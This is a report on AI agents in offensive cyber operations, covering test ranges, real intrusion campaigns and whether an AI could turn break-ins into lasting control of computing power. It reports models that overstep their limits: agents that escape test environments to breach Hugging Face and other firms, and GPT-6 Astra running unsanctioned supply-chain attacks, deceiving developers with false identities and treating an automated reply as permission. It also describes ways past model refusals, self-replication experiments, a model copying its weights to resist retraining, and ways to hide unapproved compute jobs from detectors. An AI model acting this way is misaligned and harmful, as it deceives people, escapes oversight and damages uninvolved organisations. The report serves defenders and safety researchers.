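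In other respects real networks are easier targets. Zero Energy had no old, forgotten machines and no employees who might open a malicious attachment. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre thinks it may be more secure than many live company networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Zero Energy also had no cloud identity service, which most organisations use, so the test didn't measure how well the agents would do with stolen cloud tokens.

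The same models can still fail against single targets. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* covers challenges in which an agent attacks real software, sometimes by finding a new flaw. GPT-6 Astra solved more of them than GPT-5.6 Sol, but most of the medium and hard challenges remained unsolved, and neither model solved any in the top category. A network may be easier to break into than its best-protected part because it gives attackers many routes.

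AISI tested the Astra models with their safeguards disabled. The public versions are meant to refuse such work, but that protection may not last. In mid-2026, AISI found that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap holds, an open-weight model could match GPT-6 Astra by the spring of 2027.

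These ranges do not measure R. Each attempt has one goal in one network, and AISI counts completed steps or attempts, not how many more accounts each stolen account led to. An agent could solve Zero Energy by steady accumulation, without compounding.

### What a defender would change

The Last Ones had no active defenders, and agents faced no penalty for actions that would have triggered alerts. Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines, but no security team or AI system responded to the intrusion.

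If each of the 32 steps carried Powell's 10% risk of discovery, an agent that made no mistakes would finish unnoticed only about 3% of the time. At 1% per step, it would finish unnoticed about 72% of the time. Retries, which helped so much in the first calculation, would add to the risk of discovery.

Nobody knows which of these figures is more accurate for current agents. In *AgentCyberRange*, agents sometimes altered their attack tools to get past a machine's defences, but they still left warning signs. Haigh stressed that the Zero Energy results are not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

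The fastest successful attempt on Zero Energy took 5 hours and 18 minutes, much longer than the few minutes in which some human intruders have stolen data. A company that noticed the intrusion in the first hour could have isolated the affected machines long before the agent reached its goal. However, the median dwell time (how long an intruder goes undetected) in Mandiant's cases from 2025 was more than 20 times as long as GPT-6.2 Astra's median attempt.

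Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, argue that agents have outgrown simpler tests, so tests now probably need active defenders. Such tests are more complex and expensive to build. Their results also depend on how good the defenders are, so an agent that beats one team may lose to another.

### An attack that nobody requested

In the ranges, AISI tells the agent to attack, so the results measure ability. They don't show whether an agent would attack without instructions. AISI examined that question in a separate simulation, which it reported on 28 September 2026.

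Before GPT-6 Astra's public release, AISI gave it a security test that limited what it could attack. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* reports that the model had no internet access and received a summary of earlier failed attempts at the task. AISI had switched off the model's cyber classifiers, which are filters meant to block attacks. The simulation also contained outside software that was not part of the test.

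GPT-6 Astra carried out a complete supply-chain attack on that software in 29.2% of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none. GPT-6 Astra used false identities to deceive the simulated developers and argue against accurate security reviews. The attack therefore targeted human code review, the defence that would have helped against ChainDrop.

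The 29.2% reflects both willingness and ability. A model that tried the attack in every run and succeeded in 29.2% of them would get the same score as a model that tried it in 29.2% of runs and always succeeded. GPT-5.6 Sol's lower score could mean it was less willing, less able or both. But AISI found that GPT-6 Astra engaged in unsanctioned attack activity more often than the older models, so greater skill probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

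The model's instructions mattered too. AISI reworded them to limit the test explicitly to a list of local systems, but GPT-6 Astra still completed an attack now and then. It often asked for permission first, which the older models never did. It received an automated reply to use its best judgement, and sometimes took this as approval even after noting in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

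Based on its own tests, OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* points out that OpenAI left independent findings of this kind out of its launch announcement, although it included them in the system card. Both sets of findings can be correct, because a model may respect limits in ordinary programming work but break them in a security test after other approaches have failed. Neither measures how often the model exceeds its instructions in general.

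AISI mainly cautions that the model may have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently as a result. It might have attacked more freely because it expected no real harm, or held back because it suspected a test. AISI thinks the model might attempt the same thing outside a simulation, partly because AI agents had already attacked real organisations during tests that summer.

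## What have AI agents done in real networks?

AISI's ranges show what an agent can do when researchers tell it to attack a simulated company. Agents have also attacked real organisations, mostly because people directed them to. In fewer cases, a developer or researcher was testing an agent and it attacked an organisation unconnected to the test. A developer can switch off its own agents, but if criminals are running the agents, the victim can only shut them out of its own network.

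### Thirty targets, a handful of break-ins

Anthropic described an early case in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). A Chinese state-sponsored group, which Anthropic calls GTG-1002, used Anthropic's programming assistant, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. To get round the model's refusals, the attackers pretended to work for a security firm.

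The agent looked for weaknesses in the targets' systems. Once inside, it collected credentials and tried them on other systems to work out what each one opened. This is Powell's credential chaining. Anthropic estimated that the agent did 80% to 90% of the work. People chose the targets and stepped in at perhaps four to six points in each campaign, for example to approve a break-in or the use of stolen credentials for lateral movement.

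If a campaign needs five approvals and each takes ten minutes, one person can oversee nine campaigns in an eight-hour day, so attackers still need people, but far fewer per victim.

Only a handful of the intrusions succeeded. The agent sometimes claimed to have credentials that didn't work, or presented public information as a discovery, so the attackers had to check its results. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025, banned the group's accounts and warned the victims. The bans didn't stop the group from using any credentials it had already stolen.

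### Five minutes from a search to a theft

By summer 2026, attackers no longer had to build such a system themselves. On 26 July somebody published ARTEX, a free program that uses AI agents for authorised security tests. According to Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026), attackers began using it within weeks. Its author withdrew the source code after CrowdStrike linked it to a breach at a South Korean finance company, but by then people had made more than 12,000 copies.

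ARTEX divides the work among several agents, according to Cybersecurity360's *Artex*. One breaks the operator's goal into smaller goals. Another reads a map of everything found so far and assigns short tasks, which other agents carry out with ordinary security tools. These agents add their findings to the map, which prompts a new round of tasks, so one discovery can lead to the next without human intervention. Singer and colleagues' agents improved greatly in 2025 with a similar division of labour.

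Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) describes attackers who used ARTEX to search GitHub for application secrets, the credentials that programs use to prove their identity. Developers sometimes leave these in public code by mistake, and whoever finds one can log in to the company's cloud as the program. In one case, five minutes after starting its search, an agent began taking data from a victim's Azure Key Vault, a service that companies use to store passwords and keys for other systems.

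Some of the agent's requests failed because they used the wrong version of the service's interface. About 28 seconds later, the agent had corrected them and succeeded with the same credentials, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets* (2026). The attackers had set the goal, but the agent made the correction without human help.

Infobae's *Una IA pasó de buscar claves expuestas a robar datos* (2026) stresses that five minutes was the time in one case, not an average. It is also unclear which program the agent used. Help Net Security says ARTEX, but Cybersecurity360 points out that Microsoft attributed this case only to agentic software in general.

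The leaked credential was useful because it gave access to a store of others. In the wider campaign, the attackers broke into several organisations' cloud accounts and also stole storage keys and keys to AI services, each of which could give access to something new. The five-minute timeline ends with the theft, so it doesn't show whether the attackers used what they stole to get any further.

Agents can find many leaked credentials in public code. GitGuardian, which sells software for detecting them, counted 28.65 million new ones in public GitHub code in 2025, 34% more than in 2024. More than 64% of those it had confirmed as working in 2022 still worked in January 2026. Developers often delete a leaked credential from the latest version of their code without revoking it, and anyone can still read the older versions.

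GitGuardian also planted nine credentials in a simulated repository and gave the repository to ARTEX. The agent found eight of them every time it investigated, including one that was removed in the next change to the code. It started looking for credentials within 13 seconds, even when it was told only to do a general security assessment. The model refused to use the credentials it found, so the test measured only discovery.

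### One supplier and more than 2,250 customers

A supplier's credentials can give an attacker access to many companies at once. Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) describes how Storm-0940, a group Microsoft considers aligned with the Chinese state, used ARTEX to speed up an attack on ConnectWise through the company's cloud backup service. A backup service needs standing access to its customers' data, so customers have good reason to trust it with credentials.

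The group then abused application credentials in customers' Microsoft 365 accounts. It tried to log in to more than 2,250 tenants, the separate areas that organisations have in Microsoft's cloud. This figure, from Help Net Security, counts attempts, so it measures how many organisations were exposed, not how many were deeply compromised.

The security company Wiz has since seen the group target other IT and software suppliers to reach their customers. The group's access compounded only if it used access from ConnectWise to get into those suppliers. Breaking into each one separately would just have accumulated access, although agents may have made that much quicker.

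Another group linked to China, which CrowdStrike calls VAPOR PANDA, used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations, mostly government and defence bodies, in 11 days. A person steered the agents at key points. CrowdStrike confirmed activity after a break-in at only nine of the organisations, fewer than one in 20, though some deep compromises may have gone undetected, as with SolarWinds.

The gap was even wider in a campaign that The DFIR Report's *Bissa Scanner Exposed* (2026) describes using data from an attacker's unprotected server. The attacker used AI programming tools to help run a system that scanned millions of targets for one known flaw and exploited it more than 900 times. The attacker then sorted through the resulting access and focused on selected victims. This was fast accumulation, since all the successful exploits came from the same scan.

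### Thousands of credentials in under six hours

In Google's September 2026 case, an attacker who seemed to want money started with access to a victim's cloud systems. IBTimes UK's *Google Confirms AI Ran Cyberattack With Almost No Human Intervention* reports that the attacker combined a programming chatbot, a single written prompt and a library of prepared instructions into a system that looked for weaknesses and collected credentials largely on its own. The system sent its traffic through the victim's own network addresses, so the traffic looked legitimate.

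The attacker took thousands of third-party credentials in less than six hours. Even 2,000 in six hours would be one every 11 seconds, far faster than anyone could cancel them by hand. We can't tell from this total how many other organisations the attacker entered, because many of the credentials may open the same system or have already expired.

Google's Mandiant investigators traced the break-in, from the second quarter of 2026. The headline's "almost no human intervention" describes only what happened after the attack was under way. A person had written the prompt and the instructions, and Google said it had not yet seen a fully autonomous attack on real targets.

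### Operation Snowball

In another campaign, an attacker let an AI agent run for more than two weeks with little supervision. The agent attacked a European telecommunications provider and 13 organisations that used the provider's data centre and cloud services. Malbear Labs, a security research group, found the attacker's working folder open to the internet, with more than 70 session transcripts and the agent's reports. Malbear published its findings on 8 November under the name Operation Snowball, and Infosecurity Magazine summarised them.

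The agent got its first foothold through a flaw in the provider's telephone software, which the manufacturer had fixed in August. It then used a flaw from 2020 to take full control of a machine connected to several internal networks. That machine was valuable because it led to networks that the first foothold might not have reached. A flaw from 2013 gave the agent a second foothold.

The operator's instructions were short, sometimes just "Go on" or "Stop". The operator also chose part of the network as a target, put three machines off-limits and asked about weaknesses the agent had listed. The agent ran on a version of the Chinese model DeepSeek, with a very long prompt that included an instruction to treat any refusal as a fault. Malbear found no refusals in the transcripts.

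The provider's defences stopped some of the attack. When security software blocked an attempt at privilege escalation, the agent tried something else without being told to. When the software blocked a tool for carrying traffic between networks, the agent wrote its own replacement. Blocking individual tools therefore delayed the agent but didn't contain it. Disconnecting the affected machine would have been more effective, because no replacement tool could have carried traffic through it.

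Some of the reported damage has much better evidence than the rest.

| What the agent is said to have reached | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Dozens of sets of credentials, and private keys | Session transcripts |
| A healthcare organisation's Active Directory data | Session transcripts |
| Subscribers' billing records | The agent's own reports only |
| Millions of patient records | The agent's own reports only |
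| About 80 backups from systems that monitor the provider's business customers | The agent's own reports only |

Malbear doesn't say in its post whether it checked the agent's claims with the victims, or whether the agent broke into all 13 hosted organisations. GTG-1002's agent sometimes invented results, so we should treat such claims as leads to investigate. The healthcare organisation's data is the best evidence that the agent Malbear describes got beyond the provider. Infosecurity Magazine covers how Malbear discovered the campaign but doesn't report that anyone evicted the intruder.

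### When stolen keys pay for the next search

Amazon learned about other attacks through decoys that imitated AI services. From 3 October to 5 November 2026, attackers' agents sent these decoys requests that included records of their own campaigns. *Agentic AI and Sustained Cyberattacks* reports that in the most significant campaign, attackers stole keys to AI services and used them to run agents that searched for more keys.

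Attackers can use each stolen key to pay for finding the next. Suppose agents spend $40 on AI services to find one working key, and each key lets them spend $100 before its owner cancels it. Each key then covers the cost of finding 2.5 more, so R is 2.5. If the AI company blocks unusual spending after $20, R falls to 0.5 and the attackers have to pay for half of the search themselves. The supply of leaked keys also limits growth, especially if several attackers are looking for the same ones.

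Amazon's records don't show how fast that campaign really grew. According to Eurasia Review's *When Five Minutes Is Too Late*, the records described activity at organisations Amazon could not see, and Amazon separated what it had observed from what it could not confirm.

On 20 November Amazon reported another campaign, against universities in East Asia. Some attempts failed even after extended effort. In another case, the attackers found and exploited a previously unknown flaw. The failures matter because news reports mostly cover successful attacks, which makes agents seem more reliable than they are.

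In one case linked to the security company Barracuda, an agent started from a cloud key that nobody was using. According to *Agentic AI and Sustained Cyberattacks*, it moved from system to system and token to token, and compromised about ten cloud accounts in 44 hours before someone detected it, or one every four or five hours on average. Without the time of each compromise, we can't tell whether the agent was speeding up or slowing down.

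### Agents that exceeded their task

In the following cases, nobody had told the agent to attack the victim. The agents left test environments that were supposed to keep them away from real systems.

From 11 to 13 July 2026, agents in one of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not approved. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR judged that their main aim was to understand how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers.

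The 700 agents attacked one company, so their number doesn't measure how far the access spread. But a large number of agents can help attackers if the agents share what they learn. If each agent independently has a 1% chance of finding a way in, there is a 99.9% chance that at least one of 700 will succeed and can then tell the others. Copies of the same model probably make similar mistakes, so the real advantage would be smaller.

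Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company found on 20 July, nine days after the attack began, that its own agents had probably carried it out, and moved to contain them. OpenAI could not stop the agents at their source until it knew they were responsible. It later paused part of its model training for two weeks.

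On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the tests dated back to April. A malicious package that Mythos 5 made for PyPI, the main registry for Python packages, ran on 15 systems.

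That package was a very small supply-chain compromise. The count of 15 doesn't show how many of those systems led to others, so it can't be used to estimate R. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cyber tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

A security researcher caused a similar incident at WorkOS, which provides software for developers. Help Net Security reports that the researcher was running security tests with ARTEX when the agent left its test environment and broke into an internal sales application. The application was reachable from the internet and accepted a predictable credential meant only for a developer's own machine. Nothing limited how much data the agent could copy, and the company's monitoring didn't flag the theft.

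The researcher reported the break-in to WorkOS and said they had deleted the customer data. WorkOS then blocked access from the internet to its internally developed tools and replaced the credentials for connected services. The break-in therefore had a similar cause to the attacks on leaked credentials, although the researcher had no hostile purpose. A company's defences have to stop unauthorised requests whether or not anyone intended them.

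### Mostly old routes at a lower price

Most of these agents got in or gained further access with leaked credentials, predictable passwords or known flaws. On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, but said that none of the exploited weaknesses were new (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) likewise describes six groups that used ARTEX to speed up work they already did.

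The attackers in Amazon's university case, however, used a previously unknown flaw. IBTimes UK also reports that in May 2026 Google had high confidence that criminals had used AI to help find an unknown way past a second login check in a popular program. Google worked with the program's maker to disrupt a planned mass attack. Agents can therefore open new routes, but the known cases offer much more evidence that they use old ones faster.

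The published times for these attacks also start and end at different points.

| Time | Start | End | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | Search for leaked credentials | First theft from a Key Vault | Help Net Security, on Microsoft's case |
| 15 minutes | Control of one account | Deep access to systems | Help Net Security, on a Google case |
| Under 3 hours | First targeting | Privileged access | Help Net Security, on FBI cases |
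| Under 6 hours | Automated collection inside a victim's cloud | Thousands of credentials taken | IBTimes UK, on Google's case |
| 44 hours | One unused cloud key | About ten cloud accounts | *Agentic AI and Sustained Cyberattacks* |

These are individual cases or the fastest ones in a group, so they don't show how long a typical attack takes. Speed also matters less in some of them. When a leaked key has worked for four years, its owner is little safer if an attacker takes a week to find it instead of five minutes. Speed matters more once an intruder has set off an alarm, because defenders may then have only five minutes to respond.

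Lower costs may matter more than greater speed. Suppose a thief could get $50 from a small company, but breaking in would take three hours of work by someone who could earn $100 an hour elsewhere. The attack wouldn't be worthwhile. If an agent can do the same work for $10, it would be, even though the company's defences are no weaker. The agent also has no reason to skip the dull parts of the search. The NCSC noted that these programs search exhaustively, learn immediately from failures and cost little to run at scale.

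Simple defenses can still stop attacks that take little effort to run. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*, the NCSC advises companies to limit how many requests an account can make and to plant decoy credentials, which also use up the agent's attempts. Microsoft found that decoys reduced the attack traffic that reached real systems. An agent that tries everything is more likely to hit a decoy than a person who picks two or three promising accounts.

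The NCSC considers these programs noisy and easy to detect for now. The evidence may exaggerate this, because careless attackers are easier to study and more careful ones may have used agents more quietly. Malbear and The DFIR Report both found folders or servers that the attackers had left open. In a case described by Unit 42, the agent itself exposed the attacker's tools and logs by starting a file server in the wrong place.

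In the autumn of 2026, Google's researchers predicted that stealthier attacks without human direction would begin within three to six months. The NCSC has also become more worried about the best models. *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which it published in December, warns that progress in those models changes the risk for every organisation. Its November finding that attackers' agents brought no new capability applied to the programs then in common use, many of which ran on cheap open models, so it may not hold for attackers who get access to stronger models.

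## Could an AI turn intrusions into lasting control of computing power?

An AI agent exists only while a computer runs it. An agent operating without its developer would therefore need machines to run on as well as victims to attack, whereas a human intruder locked out of a victim's network still has her own computer. In the most worrying version of compounding access, the agent breaks into computers, runs copies of itself on them and uses the copies to break into more.

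To turn intrusions into lasting control of computing power, an AI agent has to reach processors that can run it and run there without the owner noticing. If the owner notices and makes repairs, the agent has to keep its access or regain it. Each machine it holds also has to bring in enough credentials, money or new victims to replace the machines it loses and add others. Human intruders have often met some of these conditions, but few needed the victim's processors.

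### Why 600 laptops do not make a data centre

An AI model consists mainly of its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. A computer running the model must hold the weights in fast memory and read many of them for every token it writes. Developers rarely publish the size of their best closed models, but they do for open-weight ones. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 122 billion weights and uses about 10 billion of them for each token. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) ran it on two Nvidia H100 processors with 80 GB of memory each. The weights took up about 119 GB, or roughly one byte per weight.

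Suppose an intruder controls all 600 laptops at the freight company, and each has 8 GB of memory to spare. One copy of the model needs 15 laptops, so the 600 can hold 40 copies. Each laptop holds one slice of its copy, and every token has to pass through all 15 slices in order.

The laptops are far too slow, however. Each might read its memory at 50 GB a second, while an H100 reads at about 3,000. The laptops need 0.2 seconds to read 10 GB because they work one after another. The two H100s work side by side and need less than 0.002 seconds. The laptops also have to send each other their results, which adds 0.015 seconds per token if a message takes 1 millisecond in the office, or 0.45 seconds if the staff have taken their laptops home and a message takes 30 milliseconds.

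| Where one copy runs | Time per token | Time to write a million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Two H100s in one server | 0.0017 seconds | 28 minutes |
| 15 laptops in the office | 0.215 seconds | 2.5 days |
| 15 laptops in people's homes | 0.65 seconds | 7.5 days |

These are rough upper limits on speed, and real systems would be slower. Even at these limits, the 40 copies in the office would together write fewer than 190 tokens a second, about a third of the single server's rate. Either system can get more done by working on several tasks at once, but the server gains more because its processors also calculate much faster.

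People also close their laptops. If each one is on 90% of the time, all 15 in a group are on together only about 21% of the time. Moving the model is slow too. Sending 119 GB takes 16 minutes at one gigabit per second, and more than 13 hours over a home connection with an upload speed of 20 megabits per second.

A smaller model avoids much of this. One with 27 billion weights, compressed to half a byte each, needs 13.5 GB and fits on a good gaming graphics card, though it will usually be less capable. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes a test worm that ran on an open-weight model small enough for a single graphics processor. A model with a trillion weights at a byte each would need 13 graphics processors with 80 GB of memory each just to hold the weights.

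Infected laptops can also rely on an infected server with the right processor to run the AI model for them. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a worm designed this way. The laptops then serve as footholds, and the intruder needs only a few such servers. But a defender who disconnects one of those servers stops every copy of the worm that depends on it.

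### What happens to stolen computing power

Criminals already steal computing power, often by getting into a company's cloud account and starting extra machines to mine cryptocurrency at the company's expense. An AI agent could use the same access to run copies of itself, and the account's owner would have the same chances to notice.

A company may notice stolen computing power on its bill. Air and colleagues put the rent for two H100s at $5 to $8 an hour, which comes to between $3,600 and $5,760 for a month of continuous use. A company that normally spends $2,000 a month would see its bill roughly triple or quadruple. At a company that spends $5 million a month, the same theft would add about 0.1%, which might not raise any questions. The theft is therefore easiest to hide at large customers, though they are also more likely to employ people who look for it.

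If the thief has only the cloud account, the theft is fairly easy to stop once the owner notices. The owner can delete the machines and cancel the credential, or the cloud provider can suspend the account. A cryptocurrency miner would still keep the coins already mined, but an AI agent would lose the machines it was running on. So even if thieves can steal a lot of computing power in short bursts, that is weak evidence that an AI could keep control of it.

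Stolen access to an AI service is even easier to cut off, because one company runs the model and can block the account. Anthropic did this to the group that had used Claude Code against about 30 organisations. Amazon's decoys recorded attackers running agents on stolen AI keys to find more keys. These attackers came closest to using stolen computing power to get more of it, but each key worked only until somebody blocked it.

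The worm in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* runs its own model on its victims' hardware, so no AI company could have switched it off. The machines' owners can still switch them off if they know about the infection. The researchers left out stolen AI keys and cloud accounts to show that the worm could spread without them, but they add that a future worm could use both. They also note that after the first launch, the attacker pays nothing for further growth.

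### From single tasks to a chain of copies

AISI tests parts of this process separately, with tasks such as passing the identity checks that financial services require or buying computing power from a cloud provider. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives success rates for a selection of 11 of its 20 replication tests. In early 2023, the best model succeeded in less than 5% of attempts. By summer 2025, two models succeeded in more than 60%. They were best at getting money and computing power, and worst at copying themselves onto new computers and keeping access to them.

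AISI warns that the tasks are simplified and that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they would have to complete several steps in a row undetected. An agent with an independent 60% chance of passing each of four stages would complete all four only 13% of the time. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* also stresses that the results do not assess real-world risk.

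Scores on such tasks can make a model look more reliable than it is. Air and colleagues cite an earlier result in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of 20 groups of tasks, but a task counted as solved if at least one of ten attempts succeeded. Under that rule, a model that succeeded in only 7% of single attempts would score above 50%.

In the 2026 tests, Air and colleagues at the research group Palisade combined the steps in a single instruction, telling an agent to break into a named server, take its credentials and install a working copy of a model there. Each server already had suitable processors and ran a website with one easy flaw and no defences. The agents had to find the flaw themselves.

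| Model doing the work | Took full control of the server | Left a working copy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 100% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 100% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 97% | 81% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 64% | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 58% | 33% |

The percentages exclude runs in which the model refused. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused 62% of the time in this test, though the researchers could often get round its refusals by describing the task as a puzzle or a safety test. The Claude models had already mastered breaking into such easy targets by 2025, so their improvement came in the copying, which AISI had also found to be one of the hardest parts.

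The Claude models could not copy themselves because their weights stay on Anthropic's computers, so they installed the larger Qwen model instead. The second generation of copies would therefore spread at Qwen's rate, however good Claude was at installing the first.

Air and colleagues also tested whether copies could make further copies. A Qwen copy succeeded in 9% of its attacks on the next server, and the copies after that succeeded 6% of the time, on servers with different flaws. In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India with no human help after the first instruction. Making the three copies took 2 hours and 41 minutes in total. If each server had been as hard as the one in the main test, the model would have made three copies in a row only about 4% of the time.

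Multiplying these success rates by the number of suitable servers a copy tries before somebody removes it gives a reproduction number, R. At 33%, R is above one if each copy can try four such servers. At 6%, each copy would have to try 17. The experiment didn't measure how many a copy would find, because the researchers supplied the address every time. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory is probably finding reachable, vulnerable servers with the right processors.

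The test worm had to work out its own route through a network. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes 15 seven-day experiments with what appears to be the same worm, on an isolated network of 33 machines. The worm gained high privileges on an average of 23.1 machines and copied itself to an average of 20.4, with up to seven generations of copies. It also exploited three flaws that became known after its model was trained, by reading public warnings about them.

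Those results are the best evidence so far that an AI-driven worm can keep spreading by its own choices. But the researchers deliberately made the network vulnerable and did not try to make the worm stealthy, so the experiments measured growth with very few obstacles. The figure of twenty machines in a prepared network of 33 is also a poor guide to how many a worm would find in an ordinary company.

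### An AI that is already inside

An agent that works for its own developer may not have to break in. An outsider might be several steps away on the authentication graph from an account that can start jobs on the company's AI processors, but a developer that uses an agent to run experiments has to give it credentials for such an account.

If the agent could start jobs on a cluster of 100,000 processors, it could label an unapproved job as a routine experiment. Using 0.1% of the cluster would give it 100 processors, enough to run 50 copies of the larger Qwen model. A detector like *Hopper* would not flag it, because the agent would have stolen no credentials and gained no new privileges. The job would also look much like the legitimate ones around it.

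80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* discusses a 2026 METR study on whether AIs could already start unauthorised copies of themselves inside AI companies. It suggests that an agent might take extra processors just to finish its work, because developers train models to solve problems by whatever means they can find. METR found that agents routinely tried to cheat on its hardest tests. Taking processors to finish a task is very different from seeking lasting control, but the first unauthorised job could look the same in either case. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had also started on machines their developer had given them.

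Whether a model would try to copy itself seems to depend heavily on the situation. Air and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. When given the opportunity, the model copied its weights out in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% without that training. AISI did not yet have evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*.

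The insider's advantage lasts only until the developer notices. The developer owns the processors, pays for the power and can compare running jobs with approved ones. To keep control after being noticed, the agent would have to get its weights out of the company and find processors elsewhere. It would then face the same obstacles as an outsider, possibly with a much larger model to run.

### Why copies might compound

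In 2024, METR named this danger *rogue replication*, which Air and colleagues summarise as autonomous agents acquiring resources and evading shutdown. The idea doesn't require the agents to be cleverer than human intruders. Copies can work in parallel, and one that discovers a way into a common product can pass the method to all the others at once. An AI can also double its numbers with just a second server, without the hiring and training a human team would need.

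An AI agent can also use intrusions to get money and rent processors with it. By Air and colleagues' figures, one A100 processor, which is enough to run Qwen3.6-27B, rents for $1 to $2 an hour, or $24 to $48 a day. A copy that made $100 a day through fraud could pay its own rent and that of one to three more copies. It would not have to break into a data centre, but it would need payment accounts that stayed open, and the cloud provider might ask who the customer was. Renting makes the shortage of vulnerable servers matter less.

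Holden Karnofsky took the argument much further in 2022 in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, where he assumes an AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can do from a computer. Training such a model takes far more computing power than running it. Using estimates by Ajeya Cotra, he calculates that the computing power used for training could run several hundred million copies for about a year each, a number equal to roughly 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more hardware and research ways to run more copies on the same hardware, and each activity would speed up the other.

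That calculation counts processors that belong to the developer, so it describes what an insider might use or what companies might run on purpose. An agent that escaped with a copy of its weights would start with none of them. Karnofsky mostly expects people to create the huge population themselves, because it is profitable. His argument doesn't depend on intrusions compounding, so it isn't evidence that they do.

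He also considers the objection that people could unplug the servers. He accepts that this would make things harder for the AIs, and that shutting down a few places with many servers could cut their numbers drastically. But he thinks they could recruit or threaten people to rent property for them, or hide their work on a company's own machines by convincingly faking normal activity. A modest amount of protected hardware might then be enough for them to rebuild. He calls this part of his argument speculative, and it assumes that the AIs coordinate with one another and are as capable as skilled people.

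### Why the growth might stop

Copies of the same model tend to behave more alike than independent criminals do, so discovering one copy may help defenders find many others, just as FireEye's discovery of the Orion backdoor helped expose other intrusions. Security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly, quoted in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, says that sending 100 GB through a company's network for every new victim would be very noticeable. He also compares Palisade's test environments to "soft jelly" and expects the AI to do much worse in a company with even moderate monitoring.

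Air and colleagues reply that their agents used several methods to move the weights, set up each copy differently, and sometimes downloaded the model from Hugging Face instead of copying it from the first machine. Such large downloads are normal at companies that work with AI, so this is a good reply for those companies, which are also the most likely to have the right processors. But at the freight company, a server that suddenly downloaded an AI model would be hard to explain.

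Air and colleagues also argue that the copies would spread faster than people could respond, since each took 30 to 60 minutes to make. If every copy made another each hour, one would become more than 16 million within a day, but the copies would run out of servers with suitable processors long before then. Air and colleagues accept that only a small fraction of servers reachable from the internet have such processors today, although they expect the fraction to grow as companies buy more and models shrink. The concentration of processors favors the insider, who starts where they are, over the outsider.

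Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more general case against runaway growth in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They distinguish an AI's capability from its power, which is its ability to change its environment. They expect capabilities to keep rising and want to stop them from turning into dangerous amounts of power. Much of what they recommend comes from ordinary engineering, such as giving an agent only the access its task requires, using automatic circuit breakers to stop it when it crosses a safety limit, and making sure people can reverse what it does.

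They also point out that defenders can use AI to search their own systems and fix flaws before an attacker finds them. A company knows its own network and can change it, while an attacker has to discover it from outside. They treat an agent that escapes and copies itself as misaligned, meaning that it acts against what its developer or user intended. They consider catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk because we don't yet know whether the true risk is above zero. They expect the defences that already work against human attackers to help against an escaped agent too.

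AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that controlling AI systems is enough even if they are not aligned. For intrusions, the weak point in that claim is whether companies will apply the controls. Many cloud applications already have far more permissions than they need. AI may help defenders find flaws faster, but organisations were already falling behind on fixing known ones.

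Narayanan and Kapoor also expect an AI that misbehaves to fail in less important jobs before anyone trusts it with important ones. The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in the summer of 2026 partly support this, because they were a response to misbehaviour. But the agents had escaped during tests in which failure should have been safe.

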